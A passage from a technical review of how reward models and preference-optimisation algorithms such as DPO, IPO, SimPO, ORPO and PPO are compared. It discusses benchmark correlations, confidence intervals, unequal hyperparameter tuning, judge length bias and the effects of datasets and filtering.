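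The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy in its best domain. When given the user's list of points, it reached between 97.8% and 99.1%, so most of its errors come from not knowing what the user wants.

For the downstream test, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the judged outcomes was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six models would do at least as well as the first about a third of the time, and at least as well as the second about a quarter of the time.

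The reward model InternLM2-1.8B came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model, which is consistent with overoptimisation.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor. They rely partly on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark's NDCG was 0.92 or slightly higher for both tests, and InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both tests. With six models, a ranking that put the right model first and the other five in reverse order would still have an NDCG of 0.90. Ma and colleagues also report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of questions and don't account for the uncertainty from testing only six reward models, all from two families.

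### Sample sizes and independent tests

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the main correlations, calculated from the number of reward models. For R-Align, it uses seven reward models, the number that reproduces the paper's published results. The intervals treat the reward models as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

| Source and measure | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate interval |
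|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, PPE | Votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, label accuracy | Tests after RLHF | 7 | 0.37 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | Tests after RLHF | 7 | 0.95 | 0.7 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
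| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

Only the best-of-16 result for RewardBench 2 is at all precise. No study of trained policies is comparably large, because each additional reward model requires another training run and evaluation.

The designers of each benchmark also ran the experiments that support it, choosing the policy, the training method, the reward models and the outside tests. In three of the four cases, their own metric beat the older ones. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between the first RewardBench and their Arena results. But they had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and such a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unstable. Four PPE authors also worked on the Athene models, which came first and second in the vote. The voters didn't know which model was which, but an outside group might have chosen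 a different set of nine reward models.

Lai and colleagues come closest to an independent test of RewardBench 2 and PPE, because they used both benchmarks' labels to predict their own training results. But they had only seven reward models, too few to settle whether either benchmark predicts those results. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4 would take roughly 40 reward models for each benchmark, all tested with the same training setup.

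## Comparing preference-optimisation algorithms on the same data

Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to test, so researchers compare them by training a language model with each one and scoring the model's answers. In a fair comparison, every algorithm gets the same starting model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference pairs, amount of hyperparameter tuning and scoring, so that only the loss differs.

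Results with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) show how much the SFT stage can matter. Its designers intended it to train a raw language model in one stage, without SFT beforehand. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ORPO with and without a prior SFT stage, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback. One-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 (described below), while DPO scored 23.4% after a separate SFT stage. When ORPO also followed an SFT stage and dropped its own imitation term, it scored 24.1%. A researcher who compared the two methods as published would have attributed the gap to ORPO's preference loss, when it came from the training schedule.

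Unequal tuning is probably a more common fault. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers usually search many settings for their new method and compare its best result with a baseline at default settings. Part of the new method's lead then comes from the extra tuning.

### How IPO, SimPO and ORPO change the loss

Let $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$, which keeps falling as the gap $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ widens.

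IPO (identity preference optimisation) gives the gap a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5. If the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 3, the gap is 8. IPO would reduce it towards 5, while DPO would keep widening it.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and judge each answer by its average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

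$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

The margin γ is the lead the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. Suppose a preferred answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −200, and a rejected answer of 50 tokens has one of −60. The rejected answer has the higher total, but the preferred answer has the higher average per token, at −1.0 against −1.2. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the margin, and the loss is 1.04.

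Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because it is closer to what guides the model's text generation. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, so the preferred answer can still be less likely than the rejected one. In almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability. SimPO drops the reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning but warn that one is possible in principle.

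ORPO also works without a reference model. It uses p(y), the answer's probability converted to a per-token average (a geometric mean), and compares odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. For the two answers above, the values of p are 0.37 and 0.30, and the gap in log-odds is 0.30. In their main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues leave out the imitation term, since SFT has already trained the model by imitation, and multiply the gap by an adjustable β. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

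### Win rates from a model judge

Most of these comparisons use a language model to judge the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the tested model's answer is better than its own. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, with an older GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In MT-Bench, the judge rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Researchers compare training methods indirectly on all three benchmarks. They infer that one method is better if its model beats the same baseline more often or, in MT-Bench, gets a higher rating.

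Model judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one input, and then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. This correction can reverse a ranking. In figures that Meng and colleagues took from the leaderboard, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (33.2% against 29.1%), but Claude's answers were 28% shorter. After the correction, Claude had the higher rate (40.5% against 34.4%).

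Meng and colleagues' Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for answer length. With Mistral-Instruct, a method called CPO scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard and SimPO scored 21.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 23.8% and SimPO's was 32.1%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average, and Meng and colleagues suspect that this helped CPO on Arena-Hard.

A judge model may also give higher scores to bullet points, a confident tone or phrasing similar to its own, and the length correction removes these biases only to the extent that they correlate with length. The problem is worse with UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and a later version of GPT-4 judges the results. The algorithm that fits GPT-4's preferences most closely will tend to score highest, whether or not people share those preferences.

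### The margin of error

If a model wins a share p of n comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarisation test, the model trained with DPO won 91.2% of 500 comparisons with reference summaries, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.912\times 0.088}{500}} = 0.0127.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.7% to 93.7%. Seven of the eight methods tested scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, so this test can't rank them.

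The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%, with an interval from 84.3% to 90.1%. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether DPO is better, because both models summarised the same posts. DPO had 20 more wins, a four-point lead. If the two methods' results differed on only 40 posts, with DPO winning 30 and ASFT 10, the standard error of the lead would be 1.25 points and the lead would be clear. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 97 posts, and the standard error would be 1.96 points, making the lead borderline. Readers can't tell which case applies from the published win rates alone.

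These intervals account only for the random choice of test prompts. Retraining with the same method but a different random seed also changes the score. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.3 points in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, across five DPO runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Eight methods under one protocol

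Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers eight algorithms. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that their losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise. They push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down in separate terms. ASFT's alignment loss is the simplest of these. With r for an answer's log-odds, it is

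$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta r(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta r(y_l)\big).$$

For the main experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations. They then trained a separate copy of each model with each algorithm, using the same 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. They also used the 3B model for a simpler task, with 73,396 pairs from TL;DR, and trained Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 14B) on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The mathematics tests have known answers, so their scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

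The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method and report the best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. The table gives percentages for every benchmark except MT-Bench, which Kimi K2.5 judged here. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Method | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B | Maths, 14B |
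|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 | 31.0 |
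| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. At 8B, ORPO leads by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference. SimPO leads by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals overlap. Since each score comes from a single training run, neither lead is good evidence of a better algorithm.

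The pairwise methods lead the pointwise ones at 8B by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The worst pairwise method beats the best pointwise one in all four of the table's 8B and 14B columns. The same holds for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control, and on Arena-Hard.

To test the grouping, the researchers considered all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the pairwise–pointwise division produced the largest gap on each of four measures. Each result has a probability of 1 in 70 (p = 0.014) if the grouping is irrelevant. At 3B, the division produced the largest gap on two of the four measures. The test treats the methods as independent evidence, but some of their losses are closely related.

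A stronger check is to keep an algorithm's scoring rule and change only whether the loss compares the two scores or treats them separately. ORPO and ASFT differ in this way, and ORPO, which compares the scores, did 7.4 points better on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs from other published scoring rules and tested them on mathematics. With the rule from AlphaPO, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. With a rule from f-DPO, it led by 0.3 and 0.9 points.

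The pairwise methods are not always interchangeable. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, and their intervals do not overlap. But IPO led by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 after length control. Part of SimPO's Arena-Hard lead may be due to response length, because length control raised IPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.7 points and slightly lowered SimPO's.

The tuning was not quite equal either. SimPO was tested at only one learning rate at 8B, and DPO and IPO were not run at the lowest of the four rates on the Llama models because their results had been getting worse as the rate fell. At 8B, the best rate was the highest tried for DPO and IPO, and the lowest tried for APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. A wider search might therefore have improved methods in both groups, by an unknown amount.

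### Tests that still separate methods in 2026

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can still distinguish training methods on small open models, which win fewer than 30% of comparisons in the table. The benchmarks are much less useful for strong models because their baselines are old. Meng and colleagues had already reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 in 2024 with a 9-billion-parameter model.

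MT-Bench is worse than AlpacaEval 2 at separating algorithms. SimPO raised Llama-3-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 44.7%, but the model's MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, went from 8.1 to 8.0. In 2026, MT-Bench did separate pairwise from pointwise methods at 8B parameters, though not at 3B. TL;DR summarisation is now mainly useful for catching methods that fail outright.

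The mathematics tests have similar limits. For the 14B model, the eight methods score between 84% and 88% on GSM8K and below 3% on the AIME competition problems, so GSM8K is too easy and AIME too hard to distinguish the methods well. MATH500 is more useful because the pairwise methods score 54% to 55% and the pointwise ones 50% to 51%.

### Prompt bias and task difficulty

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pairwise advantage to prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to the answers to one prompt. Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. With β = 1, a pairwise loss like DPO's is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13, and ASFT's loss is 1.36. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the ranking and the gap are unchanged, so the pairwise loss is still 0.13, but ASFT's falls to 0.63.

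A pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for moving both scores together, even though this doesn't improve the ranking. The researchers prove that pairwise losses give no direct incentive for such a shift, whereas pointwise losses generally do. They argue that the shift takes up capacity that the model could have used to rank harder pairs. The gap between the two kinds of loss should appear mainly at intermediate difficulty, because a model has enough capacity to shift the scores and rank the pairs on an easy task, and can do little of either on a very hard one.

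The researchers tested this with tiny networks. Each of 2,000 examples had a number as its prompt and two numbers as its answers, and the network had to score the better answer higher. In one version, they added 0.9 to both answers whenever the prompt was below 0.5, which creates a bias without changing which answer is better. Without this bias, all the losses gave the same accuracy. With it, there was no clear difference with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses did better with three, and the difference disappeared with more than four. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias, as the theory predicts.

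The evidence from language models is weaker. At 8B, models trained with pairwise losses kept more prompt-specific bias, but the 3B results were mixed. The researchers also had no independent measure of difficulty. They classed TL;DR as easy and UltraFeedback at 3B as hard, which fits the results, but nearly every method scores above 90% on TL;DR, so a gap would be hard to see there whatever its cause. The small gap at 3B is better evidence because lower scores alone don't explain it. The pairwise lead on AlpacaEval 2 is about 8% of the average gain over SFT at 3B, compared with 29% at 8B.

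### SimPO's own comparison

Meng and colleagues also tuned their baselines, and they found large differences. They compared SimPO with eight other algorithms in four settings. The "base" settings use UltraChat for SFT and then UltraFeedback pairs. The "instruct" settings start from a released chat model, and a reward model ranks that model's own answers to make the pairs. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for the methods discussed here:

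| Setting | SFT | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO scores 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO in all four comparisons, a far larger gap than sampling error on 805 questions would produce.

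The Mistral base setting is close to one that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, with the same base model and data sources. SimPO scored similarly in both papers, with 21.5% in Meng and colleagues' and 23.1% in Gorbatovski and colleagues', but IPO scored 11.8% in the first and 24.5% in the second. The difference in starting models can't explain IPO's low score, because Meng and colleagues' model was slightly better after SFT (8.4% compared with 6.9%). Their search most likely missed the settings that suit IPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best β for IPO on this model was only 0.001. Researchers may tune every baseline in good faith and still know the good settings for their own method far better.

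SimPO has a second hyperparameter to tune, the margin γ. Fixing γ at zero shrinks its lead over DPO from 6.4 to 1.7 points on the Mistral base model, but only from 5.3 to 4.1 points on the instruct model. Removing the length normalisation drops SimPO below DPO in both settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's β and γ are difficult to set and replaces them with a single value computed from the reward gaps before training.

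Raheja and Pochhi still recommend SimPO by default in their 2026 survey, citing its consistent advantage over DPO. Their source is the original SimPO paper, so the recommendation adds no independent evidence.

### Best-case and expected performance

As in the control tasks, a method's best result after a thorough search says little to someone who can afford only three training runs.

Ahrabian and colleagues compared methods including DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own variant of DPO, which divides the log-ratios by the length of the answer. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored its answers with an existing reward model. For each method, they searched over learning rates, the number of passes through the data and the method's own settings.

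The best runs of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. SimPO's mean score was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and in a direct comparison its answers won 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. The methods differed more across settings, where SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores than DPO and many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. Comparing each method's 75th-percentile run instead of its best lowered DPO's win rate against SimPO from 47.5% to 44.3%.

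This is a real difference between the algorithms, but its size depends on the settings tested. Adding bad settings worsens the average, and there is no natural rule for which ones to include. DPO's five values of β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's four ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened the ranges until performance levelled off or became extremely variable. The best-case comparison favours SimPO, which had 24 combinations of β and γ, because the best of 24 attempts benefits more from luck than the best of five.

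The 8B results from Gorbatovski and colleagues allow a similar check on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Best setting | Mean of three best settings |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| Best pointwise method | 23.2 | 22.8 |

ORPO ranks first among the pairwise methods when each is judged by its best setting, but last when each is judged by the average of its top three settings. As a group, the pairwise methods score higher than the others on both measures. A fuller comparison would report the expected best score for each number of runs, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov proposed for control tasks, and would fix the range of settings before the first run.

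### A test bed with a known judge

Ordinary benchmarks also mix up two questions, namely how well an algorithm fits the labels and how far the labels agree with the benchmark. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, separate them by using one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the training pairs and to score the results. The idea resembles the gold model in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments. Here, it serves to compare algorithms:

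1. Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters go through SFT on 100,000 answers by a larger model.
2. The SFT model writes several answers to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
3. The judge scores them. Its favourite becomes the preferred answer, and a random one becomes the rejected answer.
4. Each algorithm trains on these pairs, and the judge compares the trained model's answers with the SFT model's on 1,024 new prompts from the same source and on AlpacaEval's 805.

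The judge's average score and the win rate are much less noisy than the usual measurements. Both rose steadily during training, while MT-Bench ratings of the same models fluctuated with no clear trend.

The paper also introduces RPO, a family of losses that use the size of the judge's preference as well as its direction. They penalise the distance between the policy's implied reward gap and the judge's reward gap. DPO corresponds to an infinite target gap with one measure of distance, and IPO to a fixed target gap with squared distance. The table gives win rates over the SFT model. The 8B results include 95% intervals over three runs, while the 70B results come from single runs.

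| Loss | 8B, same source | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, same source | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |

DPO and SimPO perform equally well on 8B models. On 70B models, DPO scores 5.2 points higher on the AlpacaEval prompts, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are independent. This is hard to reconcile with SimPO being better in general. RPO also uses the size of each preference, but it does not clearly outperform DPO.

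KTO, which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad, does worse than DPO, as one would expect if pairwise losses are better. But whether a loss is pairwise evidently isn't the only thing that matters, because RPO with squared distance does about as badly as KTO. With two answers per prompt, this RPO loss depends only on the gap between their scores, so shifting both scores equally doesn't change it.

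The measurements are clean because the test bed removes most of what makes human preferences difficult. The judge, Nemotron, is perfectly consistent, and any bias it has counts as quality. If Nemotron scores long answers higher, the algorithm that learns to write the longest ones gains an advantage. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this restriction by distinguishing the ideal goal, a helpful and honest model, from the formalised goal defined by the labels. Their experiments measure only progress towards the formalised goal.

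Unlike human labellers, the known judge is also available for training. The best online method in the study won 78.6% of comparisons with an 8B model when it used the judge to score new answers, but 57.3% when it used a reward model learned from the pairs.

### What one ranking supports

A ranking from one dataset compares the best run of each method for a particular starting model, set of preference pairs, hyperparameter search and judge. Changing any of these can change the order. ASFT comes last in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B results, but it beat ORPO and SimPO when the SFT stage used only 3% of UltraChat.

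The choice of pairs also affects the comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to label. Pairing answers from the same two Qwen models worked well for DPO on common tasks but was less reliable for IPO and SimPO. When the dataset was large, random pairs and UltraFeedback's original pairs suited IPO and SimPO considerably better than DPO. Comparing the three algorithms on just one of these collections would therefore partly measure how well the pairs suited each algorithm.

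When a comparison includes many methods, the top score is likely to be partly due to luck. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* covers 20 variants of DPO. On GSM8K with the 1.5B model, ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than ordinary DPO over five seeds, with a p-value of 0.013. That would pass the usual 0.05 threshold for a single comparison, but it fails the threshold of 0.0026 that applies after correcting for 19 comparisons. The study also found that rankings reversed between model sizes.

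The advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones has better support because it recurs across three model families, two kinds of task and several scoring rules, though not at every model size. No pairwise loss has beaten the others as consistently. Their best scores are so close that computing requirements and ease of tuning are better reasons for choosing one. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO took about 20% less time to run and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO, because it does not run a reference model.

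## Comparing methods that were trained on different data

Most published scores come from separate papers, each with its own preference pairs. A reader who puts two of them side by side cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from the data. This invented example has two methods and two datasets, with only two of the four scores published:

| Invented scores | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
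|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | not published |
| Method B | not published | 68 |

Suppose the published scores are 60 for method A, trained on dataset 1, and 68 for method B, trained on dataset 2. We can't tell from these scores whether B is the better method. If A would score 61 when trained on dataset 2 and B would score 67 when trained on dataset 1, then B is better by seven points on either dataset. But if A would score 68 on dataset 2 and B would score 60 on dataset 1, the methods are equally good and the data explains the whole eight-point gap.

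Write $y_{A1}$ for A's score on dataset 1, and so on. The algorithm effect is B's average lead when both methods use the same data:

$$\text{algorithm effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{B1}-y_{A1})+(y_{B2}-y_{A2})\big].$$

The data effect is the average gain from moving to dataset 2 without changing the method:

$$\text{data effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{A2}-y_{A1})+(y_{B2}-y_{B1})\big].$$

These two add up to the published gap, $y_{B2}-y_{A1}$. The gap of eight points therefore gives their sum but not the size of each.

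The interaction is the amount by which B's lead changes between datasets:

$$\text{interaction} = (y_{B2}-y_{A2})-(y_{B1}-y_{A1}).$$

Suppose method A scores 60 when trained on dataset 1 and method B scores 68 when trained on dataset 2. If A would score 62 on dataset 2 and B would score 58 on dataset 1, then B is two points worse than A on dataset 1 and six points better on dataset 2. Which method is better therefore depends on the dataset, and the interaction between method and dataset is eight points.

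### PPO and DPO on five datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled in every cell of a table like this with real results. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it separately with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the pairs used for DPO and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The scores are averages over six kinds of skill, measured with 11 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 56.8.

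| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023 votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scores higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. With the algorithm held fixed, the scores for two of these datasets differ by nearly three points on average, about four times the gap between algorithms. The datasets also rank in the same order under both algorithms.

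If one paper had reported only PPO on HH and another only DPO on UltraFeedback, DPO would seem 3.1 points better. In the full grid, switching to UltraFeedback raises the score by 3.75 points on average, and switching from PPO to DPO lowers it by 0.65. DPO scores higher in ten of the 20 possible pairings of PPO on one dataset with DPO on a different one, so a reader who compared papers without checking the data would do no better than chance at picking the better method.

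In some skills, the gap between PPO and DPO depends more on the dataset than the averages suggest. On truthfulness, PPO scored 2.2 points higher than DPO with UltraFeedback and 8.0 points lower with Nectar. Ivison and colleagues list safety among the skills that PPO improves most, with an average gain of 2.3 points, but that gain comes from one dataset, the Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO cut it only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower on average. The coding result is more consistent, since PPO led on all five datasets.

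These models are now old, and there is little later evidence on the same question. Malik and colleagues report that their best PPO policy outperformed a DPO model trained on the same preference data. But that policy was the best of many PPO runs, and most of the runs that performed reasonably well only matched DPO.

### Stored answers and new ones

DPO and PPO started from the same preference pairs, but DPO learned from the stored answers and PPO from new answers it generated. PPO's lead in the grid is therefore not purely an algorithm effect in the usual sense, which assumes both algorithms train on the same text.

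Tang and colleagues found that sampling new answers from the policy helps even when the loss function stays the same. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to PPO therefore probably comes from the new answers, and DPO can benefit from them too if someone keeps sampling and labelling new pairs.

How useful new answers are depends on how well they are scored. In Sun and colleagues' test bed, the best online method lost most of its advantage over the SFT model when a learned reward model replaced the judge.

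The reward model is another component that DPO lacks. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model for UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter one, the PPO policy's average rose from 62.2 to 62.8. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of datasets gave an average of 61.6. PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback therefore ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the reward model.

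Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher choosing a training program for a fixed set of pairs can count the scorer and new answers that PPO produces as part of PPO. Testing whether PPO's update rule is better than DPO's requires giving both methods the same supply of new answers and the same scorer.

### What varies between datasets

Preference datasets can differ in their prompts, size, and filtering, in who wrote and who labelled the answers, and in how far the answers are from what the policy would write. Papers that compare datasets usually change several of these at once.

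Which skills improve depends on the prompts in the training data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with DPO on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of only programming questions. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its average over 14 benchmarks rose only from 50.1 to 50.2. This dataset would rank first in a paper that tested only programming, but might rank last in one that tested mainly general knowledge.

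The rule for choosing the preferred answer affects results even when the prompts and answers stay the same. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for individual qualities. Ivison and colleagues got an average benchmark score of 60.3 when they picked the preferred answer by the overall score and 61.0 when they averaged the separate scores, a difference as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

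Their experiments also give a rough estimate of how much dataset size affects scores. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the DPO score by 1.1 points, and cutting HH from 158,530 pairs lowered it by 0.3. But larger datasets don't always produce higher scores. Training on a HelpSteer dataset with only 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, about the same as training on the full HH.

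A dataset's name may not identify its contents. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets from the SimPO project with "ultrafeedback" in their names. These keep UltraFeedback's prompts, but the answers are new samples from language models, and the labels come from the reward model ArmoRM instead of GPT-4. A SimPO score on the newer pairs and a DPO score on the original ones therefore come from different data, although both papers may use the name UltraFeedback.

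### Filters that disagree

Filtering can change a dataset as much as replacing it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) kept only 10% of the pairs in each of four datasets. Models trained on the selected pairs beat models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of comparisons. A new method tested on filtered pairs could therefore beat a baseline trained on the unfiltered set without being a better method.

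Researchers disagree on which preference pairs to keep. Qi and colleagues use a model already trained with DPO and compute its implied reward gap for each pair, which is positive when the answer labelled as preferred gets the higher implied reward. They keep the pairs with the lowest gaps, arguing that there is most left to learn from these. Because the gap is signed, they first select the pairs where the implied reward most strongly favours the rejected answer. Djuhera and colleagues do nearly the opposite, using a separate reward model to remove every pair in which the rejected answer scores higher.

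Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of score. Their measure subtracts the size of the language model's implied gap from the size of the reward model's gap, so it favours pairs with a large reward-model gap and a small language-model gap. In one of their examples, the reward model wrongly scores an incorrect answer 6.2 points above a correct one, while the language model scores the correct answer 5.5 points higher. The measure is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the pair gets a low rating. Qi and colleagues' rule would rank the same pair near the top, because the language model's signed gap is −5.5. A filter that only required agreement with the reward model would also keep it.

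All three groups report better results from their filters. They may all be right for their own models and datasets, but the conflict makes "high-quality pairs" a poor description of a method's training data.

### The 2025 comparison of five datasets

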